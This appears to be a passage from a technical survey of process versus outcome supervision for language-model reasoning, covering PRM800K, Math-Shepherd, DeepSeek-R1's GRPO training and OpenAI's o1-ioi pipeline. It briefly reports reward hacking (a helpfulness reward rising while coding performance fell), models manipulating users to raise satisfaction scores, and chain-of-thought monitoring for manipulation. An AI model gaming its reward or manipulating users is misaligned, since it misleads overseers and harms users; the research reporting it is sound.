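Without a reward model, the two kinds of supervision gave similar final-answer errors, 23.5 and 22.3 per cent. Outcome supervision used a small fraction of the labelling, but its trace error was higher. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12, the right answer.

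Uesato and colleagues compared a trace error of 12.4 per cent, which they gave as the best result from training directly on final answers, with 3.8 per cent for their best process-based method. Their table shows that the 12.4 per cent came from a model that started from five examples. A model that first learned from human-written solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7 per cent, with the same ORM choosing the answer. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from whether the model had learned from people's written reasoning. The raters' ranges for 12.4 and 3.8 per cent also overlap.

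Although the ORM was trained on final-answer labels, its judgements matched step labels more closely. On solutions whose steps people had marked, it agreed with the step labels 85 per cent of the time and with the final-answer labels 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it is easier for a model to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer itself and compare. Since bad steps usually lead to wrong answers in mathematics, looking for them is a good way to predict the outcome.

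This may explain why training against the ORM's scores worked better than training against the final answers. For models that started from five examples, switching to the ORM's scores reduced final-answer error from 16.6 to 13.8 per cent and trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. The ORM provided something close to process supervision without anyone marking individual steps. Uesato and colleagues warned that this may not happen in other domains. A user-satisfaction score, for example, can rise because the system manipulates people, and training a model to predict that score would not teach it to mark manipulation as a mistake.

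Human step labels brought no clear benefit as a training reward. The PRM-trained model did slightly worse than the ORM-trained one on both kinds of error, although the differences are small and 1,560 annotated solutions may have been too few. The PRM was useful for deciding when not to answer. Leaving out the 30 per cent of questions where the chosen solution scored lowest cut one system's final-answer error from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent.

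Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere. One of their reasons was that if people judge an action on its own merits, the system gains nothing by influencing users to give better ratings later. However, process feedback requires someone who knows what a good step looks like. With outcome feedback, developers can optimise a computer chip's layout for area and power consumption without knowing how to design one, but with process feedback they need an expert to judge each design decision. Uesato and colleagues suggested iterated amplification as one way to extend what people can judge.

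### PRM800K and selection on harder problems

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from GPT-4 and tested them on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

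Many wrong solutions contain an obvious error, and labelling them teaches a PRM little. The researchers therefore mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current PRM scored highly, since it must have misjudged at least one step. They retrained the PRM several times as labels came in. Labelling stopped at the first wrong step, so the only information step labels added to outcome labels was where the first mistake occurred in an incorrect solution. This kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple.

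To test the reward models, they sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held out of training. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the ORM and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent examinations and competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM got 72.9 per cent right, compared with 63.8 per cent for the ORM and 61.3 per cent for voting.

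The two large reward models had learned from different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of randomly sampled solutions, while PRM800K contained mostly wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation. Because new human labels would have cost too much, the large PRM acted as the labeller. They trained three series of small reward models on the same solutions:

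- PRMs, with the large PRM's label for each step.
- ORMs, with the large PRM's verdict on the solution as a whole.
- ORMs, with a label that said only whether the final answer was right.

The small PRMs did best at every training set size. ORMs trained on the large PRM's labels did better than those trained on final-answer labels. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to final-answer checking, which gives full credit to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The most informative comparison is between the small PRMs and the ORMs trained on the large PRM's labels, because the same strong model produced both sets of labels, but only the small PRMs' labels showed where the mistake was. In the same setting, choosing convincing wrong solutions for labelling made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

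These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's finding that process and outcome supervision lead to similar accuracy. Lightman and colleagues thought the amount of supervision explained most of the difference, since their experiments suggested that a little process supervision gives similar results to a lot of outcome supervision. PRM800K had about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind's dataset.

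An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. The preprint *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) claimed that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and also gave better results. This mattered for the argument over process-based systems because Ought had conceded that end-to-end training would almost always do better on any single metric. In this case, the reward model trained with step labels did better on the share of correct final answers.

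The claim is based only on using the reward models to select among generated solutions. Lightman and colleagues used one fixed generating model at each scale and deliberately did not train it with reinforcement learning, which they described as a natural next step. Their experiments therefore do not show whether a model trained on the PRM's scores would learn to reason better or to exploit the PRM's mistakes. The comparison also leaves out the labor of labeling. A program can label any number of solutions to MATH problems for an ORM by checking their final answers, but people had to read the solutions in PRM800K step by step.

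### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so other researchers looked for automatic ones. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, an idea from Monte Carlo tree search. The procedure needs only problems with known final answers.

1. A model writes a solution, and the program cuts it off after the step to be labelled.
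2. Another model, the completer, continues from that point eight times.
3. The program compares the eight final answers with the known one. If two are right, the step's soft label is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.
4. The program repeats this for the other steps, and developers train a PRM on the labels.

A step can also be given a hard label, which is one if any continuation succeeds and zero if none does, so the step with two successes out of eight counts as good. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these fitted ordinary language-model training, and they found that the choice of label made little difference to the results. They labelled about 440,000 solutions, roughly six times as many as in PRM800K.

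To check the labels, they marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With a strong completer and four continuations per step, 86 per cent of the hard labels were correct. More continuations made the hard labels worse, because the completer had more chances to reach the right answer by luck. If each continuation from a bad step has a 10 per cent chance of ending in the right answer, the chance that at least one does is 34 per cent with four continuations and 57 per cent with eight.

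When the PRM chose among 256 solutions per problem from a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, it picked a correct one for 44.5 per cent of the MATH test problems, against 40.4 for an ORM and 39.4 for a majority vote. The differences were smaller when stronger models generated the solutions. For DeepSeek's model with 67 billion weights, the figures were 47.0, 45.3 and 45.4.

Wang, Li and colleagues also used the PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the model in small steps towards higher reward. Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights, scored 28.6 per cent on MATH before this training. Rewarding it with the ORM at the end of each solution raised the score to 31.3, and rewarding it with the PRM after every step raised it to 33.0. On GSM8K, its score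 rose from 77.9 to 81.8 with the ORM and to 84.1 with the PRM. Step rewards therefore helped these small models, but more than half of each gain was also achieved with the ORM. Both rewards came from learned models, and the comparison did not include training on final answers checked by a program, the reward that R1 later used.

Before the model was trained with reinforcement learning, the PRM chose better solutions on MATH than a majority vote did (37.3 against 35.1 per cent), but afterwards it chose worse ones (41.1 against 42.3). Wang, Li and colleagues thought the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model. Continuing the training would then require generating and labelling new solutions.

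Step labels can also come from splitting the problem into sub-questions. In *AutoPRM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a model turn each sentence of a known solution into a sub-question and its answer, then trained a checker to predict whether a solver's intermediate answers matched the known ones. This method labels the steps themselves, but it needs a worked solution to every training problem, and the sub-questions follow that solution's approach.

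### What the automatic labels measure

A label based on continuations measures the expected outcome of a step, so it depends on the completer's ability as much as on the step's validity. In the flawed bus solution, a competent completer continuing from "12 × 25 = 290" will usually calculate 116 bus riders, divide by 30 and round up to four. Nearly all the continuations reach the correct answer, so the false step gets a label close to one. On a hard problem, the completer can fail all eight times after a valid step, which then gets a label of zero.

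The Qwen team at Alibaba ran into this problem when it built its own PRM. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compares PRMs trained on labels from three sources: continuations, a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step, and the people who labelled PRM800K. The team tested each PRM on choosing the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and it is low if either is low.

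| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The PRM trained on continuation labels was best at choosing solutions but worst at finding errors, even though it had over three times as much data as the one trained on human labels. It fell furthest behind on hard problems. It found errors better than the human-label PRM on GSM8K, with an F1 score of 74.0 against 68.2, but scored only 19.8 against 44.3 on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Wang, Li and colleagues hand-checked their labels only on GSM8K, so their 86 per cent figure is weak evidence of label quality on harder mathematics.

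None of these three PRMs beat a simple majority vote among the eight solutions, which got 66.2 per cent right.

Part of the explanation is that choosing solutions is a poor test of a PRM. The test counts only final answers, so a PRM loses credit for correctly rejecting a right answer with faulty working and gains credit for missing the fault. Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions with right answers and found that many contained wrong steps, and that the share rose with the difficulty of the problems. They then tested PRMs on ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, which an ORM's label marks as correct. An openly released PRM from the Math-Shepherd project caught 13.9 per cent of the errors on average, and one trained on PRM800K caught 38.2 per cent.

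Some process reward models (PRMs) had in effect become outcome reward models. If a PRM scores the reasoning, its lowest score should often fall in the middle of a solution. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the released models they examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. Developers had tuned these models to choose right answers, and the models had come to rely on the final answer when scoring.

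Automatic labels also change how the scores should be combined. Multiplying them makes sense when each score is the probability that one step is correct. A PRM trained on continuations instead predicts how the whole solution will end, so five scores of 0.90 mean that the solution has about a 90 per cent chance of being right. Multiplying them to get 0.59 counts the same risk five times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better for these PRMs, while the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judging model.

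To fix this, they kept a solution only if the continuations and the judging model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40 per cent of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They used a larger collection, filtered the same way, to train two PRMs. The one with 7 billion weights scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat majority voting by 1.4 points, and the one with 72 billion scored 78.3 on ProcessBench.

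Even the larger PRM was hardly better at choosing answers than Qwen's own ORM of the same size, getting 69.3 per cent right against 68.9. The step labels made a large difference in finding errors, since the ORM scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues simply prompted to check the steps, scored 87.9, higher than any of the PRMs.

Researchers have since trained step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. DeepSeek, whose researchers had worked on Math-Shepherd, left PRMs out of R1's training, partly because automatic step labels were unreliable and human labeling did not scale.

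## Reinforcement learning on final answers: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, whose researchers had collected the PRM800K step labels, announced o1. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying examination for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74.4 per cent of the problems with a single attempt at each, while GPT-4o, the company's flagship until then, solved 9.3 per cent. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described in detail how it had trained a model to similar scores by marking only final answers.

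### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the improvement to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the model to use its chain of thought productively. According to the post, o1 learned through this training to recognise and correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one failed. Designers had previously written such skills into programs, as in least-to-most prompting and tree of thoughts.

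The post also contained two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy. In one, accuracy rises steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, and in the other it rises with the amount of computation the model spends on each problem. Both plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much computation as the one before.

OpenAI did not say how it computed the rewards, which algorithm it used, what problems the model practised on, or whether the model first learned from worked solutions. Users could not study the model's reasoning either, because OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought and showed a summary written by a model. Its reasons for hiding the chain were user experience, competitive advantage and safety. On safety, OpenAI argued that developers may one day want to read the chain for signs that a model is manipulating its user. It said this requires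 the model to be free to write its thoughts unaltered, so developers cannot also train the chain to comply with policies or please users. Without that training, the chain may contain things that users should not see.

Outside researchers therefore had to guess, and four hypotheses were common:

- *Guess and check.* The model writes many solutions, a program keeps those with right answers, and the model trains on them.
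- *Step rewards.* The model trains against the scores of a process reward model.
- *Search.* A scoring model guides a search through partial solutions, and the model learns to reproduce what the search finds, much as AlphaGo Zero did.
- *Constructed corrections.* Developers splice wrong attempts and a right one into a single chain, with a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" between them, and the model learns to imitate the result.

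A week after the launch, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported another guess, that o1 had learned from step-by-step examples written by people.

The post gave some evidence that learned scores were involved somewhere. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 solutions to each AIME problem and ranked them with "a learned scoring function", o1's accuracy rose to 93 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a majority vote among 64 solutions. The company therefore had a reward model that could pick out o1's better answers. It did not say whether that model scored steps or whole solutions, or whether it was used in training. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that o1 learned to backtrack and correct itself on its own while the team was discussing how to make it do so. If so, constructed corrections are an unlikely explanation, but Brown's remark is consistent with any of the first three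 explanations.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and the December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2. Given DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1, the more elaborate hypotheses about o1 are not needed to explain the scores, though the account does not establish what OpenAI did.

### How GRPO turns marks into training

DeepSeek trained two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, went through several further stages. DeepSeek trained both with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares a model's answers to the same question with each other.

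1. The program took 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each.
2. A second program marked every answer. For a mathematics problem it read the final answer from a box and compared it with the known one, giving a reward of one for a match and zero otherwise. For a programming problem it ran the code against tests.
3. The program computed an advantage for each answer, which says how much better it did than the other answers to the same question.
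4. The training algorithm changed the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of answer i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std, where the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are calculated from the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers to the school-bus problem are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. How strongly training encourages or discourages each answer therefore depends on how rare right answers are in the group.

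| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally. If each answer has a 15 per cent chance of being right, all 16 are wrong about 7 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 per cent, all 16 are wrong about 85 per cent of the time, so most of the computation spent on that question is wasted.

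An answer's advantage applies to all of its text. One of the four right answers to the bus problem might contain the trace error 12 × 25 = 290. That false line gets the same +1.73 as the correct lines around it, while an answer whose reasoning is correct until a slip in the last division gets −0.58 throughout. Outcome training can still improve individual steps, because over many samples a bad step leads to a wrong answer more often than a good one does, but it corrects only the errors that affect the mark.

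The full objective adds two restraints. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − βD.

The term clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is ρ held between those two limits, so making a good answer more likely no longer raises the objective once ρ passes 1 + ε. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit that a good answer reaches only when it has become 11 times as likely. The other restraint is a penalty based on D, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself. D = u − log u − 1, where u is the answer's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the updated model. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and 0.31 when the answer is half as likely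 under the updated model (u = 2). DeepSeek multiplied D by β = 0.001, which made the penalty tiny next to advantages of around one. It also replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from its starting point.

PPO, the older algorithm that Wang, Li and colleagues used with Math-Shepherd, usually needs a second large model, called the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO instead waits until the answers are complete and uses the group's average reward. This reduces memory use and tuning more than it improves results. In DeepSeek's test on MATH with a 16-billion-weight model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close to it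 after careful tuning.

### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and had only learned to continue text. Developers normally train such a model on good answers before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero, partly because human solutions often leave out the checking and reflection that went into them.

The run lasted 10,400 steps. The model wrote 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total, and training took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, assuming $2 per processor-hour. That figure excludes the far larger cost of the base model.

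According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, well above the average human competitor. Taking a majority vote among its answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent, so self-consistency still helped a model that had learned to check its own work. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems improved early and then levelled off at 90 to 95 per cent, while accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

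DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained conventionally from the same base model, scored 39.2 per cent on the AIME. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, it scored 59.1 per cent, against 75.8 for R1-Zero. But R1-Zero was much worse at following instructions about the form of an answer, scoring 46.6 per cent on a benchmark where V3 scored 86.1. R1-Zero's gains were largest on the kinds of task that its training had graded. The two models differed in their training data as well as their rewards, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from the rewards alone.

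The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Nothing in the reward favoured length, but the model learned to produce longer working because it led to right answers more often. DeepSeek also influenced the length by limiting answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubling the limit, at which point both length and accuracy jumped.

Three people at DeepSeek listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", to track changes in the model's reasoning. The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. These counts are a crude measure of how much checking the model did, because longer answers have room for more words of every kind and the surge in "wait" roughly coincided with the higher limit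 on length.

In a sample from partway through training, R1-Zero had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. It squared the equation, isolated the inner root, squared again, and got a fourth-degree equation in x. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over from the original equation. Nobody had written a rule telling it to do this when the algebra became unwieldy. Unlike the search in tree of thoughts, which follows its designer's rules, R1-Zero could return to any earlier point in its own text. The sample doesn't show whether training created this habit or strengthened one the base model already had.

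Leaked test problems could inflate scores like these. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared any run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but DeepSeek acknowledged that the filter misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75 per cent of its problems and o1 solved 80 per cent, so memorised problems can explain at most a small part of the results.

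The method also depended heavily on the base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion weights, but their answers grew longer and repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Training a smaller model on solutions that a larger one had found worked better than having it find them by trial and error. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but the same base model reached 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek instead used supervised learning on 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1.

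### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four stages.

1. *Cold start.* The base model learned from thousands of long solutions in a readable, conversational style.
2. *First reinforcement learning stage.* The model trained on problems with checkable answers, as R1-Zero had, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
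3. *Second supervised stage.* DeepSeek sampled solutions from the stage-two model and kept the correct, readable ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on the whole collection.
4. *Second reinforcement learning stage.* Over 1,700 steps, the model trained on checkable problems and, in the last 400 steps, on general requests marked by reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

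DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The benchmarks in the table include CNMO, a Chinese national mathematics olympiad for secondary schools, and Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates competitors.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
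| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

Learning from readable examples immediately improved instruction-following, but left the model well behind R1-Zero in mathematics. DeepSeek attributed this to the small number of cold-start examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. R1 finished slightly ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME and far ahead in programming, but stayed behind on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. Those two shortfalls fit DeepSeek's hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning can hold a model back, although R1 and R1-Zero differed in too many ways to test it with these results.

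The last stage also showed a risk of replacing a program that checks answers with a learned reward model. When DeepSeek trained for longer against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek called this reward hacking, so it used those rewards only in the final 400 steps.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards and tree search

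DeepSeek tried both main alternatives early in the project. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models (PRMs). It is hard to define a single step outside well-defined school problems. It is also hard to check large numbers of steps reliably. And a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so developers have to keep retraining it, which takes more computation and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged that their benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation.

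The team knew process reward models (PRMs) well. DeepSeek credits two researchers with showing that outcome rewards alone produce long chains of thought, and one of them, Peiyi Wang, was Math-Shepherd's lead author. In Math-Shepherd, too, the PRM had fallen behind the model it was training.

Inspired by AlphaGo, DeepSeek used Monte Carlo tree search to find answers. It prompted the model to divide its answers into parts with tags, and a pre-trained value model guided the search towards promising parts. DeepSeek then trained both the generating model and the value model on the answers found, and repeated the cycle.

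DeepSeek ran into two problems when it scaled this up, the first being the number of possible continuations. A chess position allows a few dozen moves, but a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every point, and the possibilities multiply with each one. DeepSeek capped how far the program could extend each node of the tree, but the search then sometimes got stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The second problem was the value model, which guided every step, so its quality limited the quality of the answers. AlphaGo had depended on its value model continuing to improve, but DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough to do so.

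PRMs, PPO's value model and the value model in tree search all have to score a solution before it is finished. That is difficult because the model might correct an error two pages later, and a step that looks wasted may be the one that exposes the error. GRPO with checked answers avoids this problem by scoring only finished answers, but it has to generate 16 of them to get a training signal from each question.

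In January 2025, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported the same choice in *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Its model reached strong results without Monte Carlo tree search, value functions or process reward models. It relied instead on long contexts, which let it write and reread a great deal of text while working on one problem. The model also learned to plan, reflect and correct itself, and the paper compares lengthening the context to giving a search program more steps. On this view, the model still searches, but inside one chain of thought and without a program to direct it.

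Two teams got strong results without step rewards or tree search, which is good evidence that neither is necessary but much weaker evidence that they do not help. DeepSeek published no scores for its abandoned attempts, and it did not report training the same model on the same problems with the same computation, with and without step rewards. Its clearest evidence of reward hacking comes from the helpfulness model, which judges whole answers on a matter of preference, and a PRM for mathematics may be easier or harder to exploit. DeepSeek wrote that its failures do not imply these methods cannot produce good reasoning models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reconstructs the project as three rounds of revision with two abandoned branches, but it relies on DeepSeek's own publications, so it does not independently explain why the branches failed.

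### The structure people still supplied

People made many decisions about which incentives to give R1-Zero, although DeepSeek described the model as needing only the right incentives to develop its reasoning by itself.

The most important choice was which problems to train on. R1's training collection held 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and 15,000 logic problems. The logic problems included the Game of 24, for which Yao and colleagues had written a search program. A program could check the answers to all these problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. The marking was less exact for some subjects. A model that guesses on a four-option science question earns the full reward a quarter of the time, whatever its reasoning.

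Building the checks sometimes took substantial work. The official tests for more than 7,000 contest problems were not public, so DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then threw out tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed known incorrect solutions.

DeepSeek also prompted R1-Zero to think first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part, and enforced this format with a reward weighted equally with the accuracy reward. It deliberately left any mention of checking, backtracking or splitting the problem out of the prompt, so that it could observe what the model would do without hints.

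R1 received much more guidance than R1-Zero. To make its cold-start examples, DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct and readable ones. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in natural, conversational prose, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred reasoning that begins by making sure it has understood the problem and then includes reflection and verification. It also had the model write as "I", because users found that more engaging. DeepSeek warned that R1's vivid style of thinking might lead users to trust it more than they should, since these patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". When R1 double-checks its work, it is therefore partly following a style DeepSeek chose, through examples that R1-Zero never had.

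The language-consistency reward was the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, such as English for an English question. DeepSeek tested it on a 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's output. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward kept the model to one language and left its performance in mathematics about the same, but made it slightly worse at programming. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people could read the resulting chains of thought.

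None of these choices divided a problem into parts for the model, scored its intermediate steps or told it when to backtrack. DeepSeek also advises users not to put worked examples in the prompt, as early chain-of-thought prompting did, because such examples consistently lowered R1's performance. It recommends stating the problem directly and specifying only the format of the answer.

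## Designed pipelines compared with outcome-trained models

Least-to-most prompting and tree of thoughts are both designed pipelines, which are fixed programs of model calls written by people. To find out whether outcome training makes pipelines unnecessary, a researcher would run one model with and without a pipeline, train it further on final answers, and then repeat the comparison. OpenAI came close to this with programming contests. Most other comparisons set an older model with a pipeline against a newer model without one, so it is hard to separate the effect of the pipeline from that of the model.

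### o1-ioi and o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks with different limits on the input, so a program too slow for large inputs still earns some points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further on programming problems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the model could already run and correct its own code. OpenAI added a pipeline similar to that of AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests.

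1. The team made a separate version of the problem for each subtask, leaving out the other subtasks.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The pipeline collected 256 inputs that at least 75 per cent of the checkers had accepted.
4. The pipeline ran every candidate program on these inputs and grouped programs that gave identical outputs into clusters.
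5. It ranked the clusters by the average score of their programs. The score combined a learned scoring function with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the example tests in the problem statement. A cluster also lost points each time the pipeline submitted one of its programs.
6. It submitted up to 50 programs, taking turns among the subtasks and starting with the hardest. After solving an easy subtask, it rejected candidates for harder ones that disagreed with the solution on the easy inputs.

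Clustering gets around a problem with voting on programs. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, but they do give the same outputs.

OpenAI measured the effect of the pipeline in simulated contests from Codeforces.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi without the pipeline | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the example tests | 2092 |
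| o1-ioi with the full pipeline | 2214 |
| o3, early version | 2724 |

The three o1-ioi rows use the same model, so the 407-point gain across them comes from the pipeline. One rule, never to submit a program that fails the example tests, added 285 of those points, and the rest of the pipeline added 122. OpenAI's next model, o3, did not use the pipeline and scored 510 points more than o1-ioi did with the full pipeline.

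At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. Fifty random picks from its programs would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the pipeline did not select many of them. Its selections gained 57 points over random picks, compared with the 206 gained by allowing 10,000 submissions.

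OpenAI later tested o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. This time the model received each whole problem in one prompt and wrote 1,024 programs for it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared their outputs on small inputs. OpenAI pointed out that this check performs part of the function of o1-ioi's pipeline, although nobody had designed it into o3.

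The comparison is too weak to establish OpenAI's conclusion that "large-scale RL training alone" can produce results at this level. The o3 model had received more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the olympiad also had more recent training data. OpenAI ran that test after the contest, though it says that the contest took place after the model's training cut-off and that a search found none of the problems in the training data. It published no score for o3 inside o1-ioi's pipeline, so the pipeline might have improved o3 as well. A rule outside the model still chose 50 programs from 1,024. The results do show that further training raised scores more than this particular pipeline had, with far fewer samples.

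Training also helps on tasks that lack the information a pipeline relies on. OpenAI tested its models on 65 project-style coding tasks from the company HackerRank. These tasks come without example tests, which the most valuable rule in o1-ioi's pipeline requires. o1-preview, the first public version of o1, completed about 10 per cent more of the tasks at the first attempt than GPT-4o, and o1 improved on that by another 3 per cent.

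### Medprompt and o1-preview

Medprompt is a pipeline for multiple-choice medical questions. It searches a database for solved questions similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt, with explanations that GPT-4 wrote. It leaves out any explanation that led to a wrong answer. The pipeline then asks the new question several times, each time with the answer options in a different order, and takes a majority vote. Medprompt cut GPT-4's errors on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, by almost half.

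Medprompt's developers later compared it with a plain request to o1-preview on nine benchmarks, and o1-preview did better on eight (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024, *From Medprompt to o1*). The table shows results for five of the nine.

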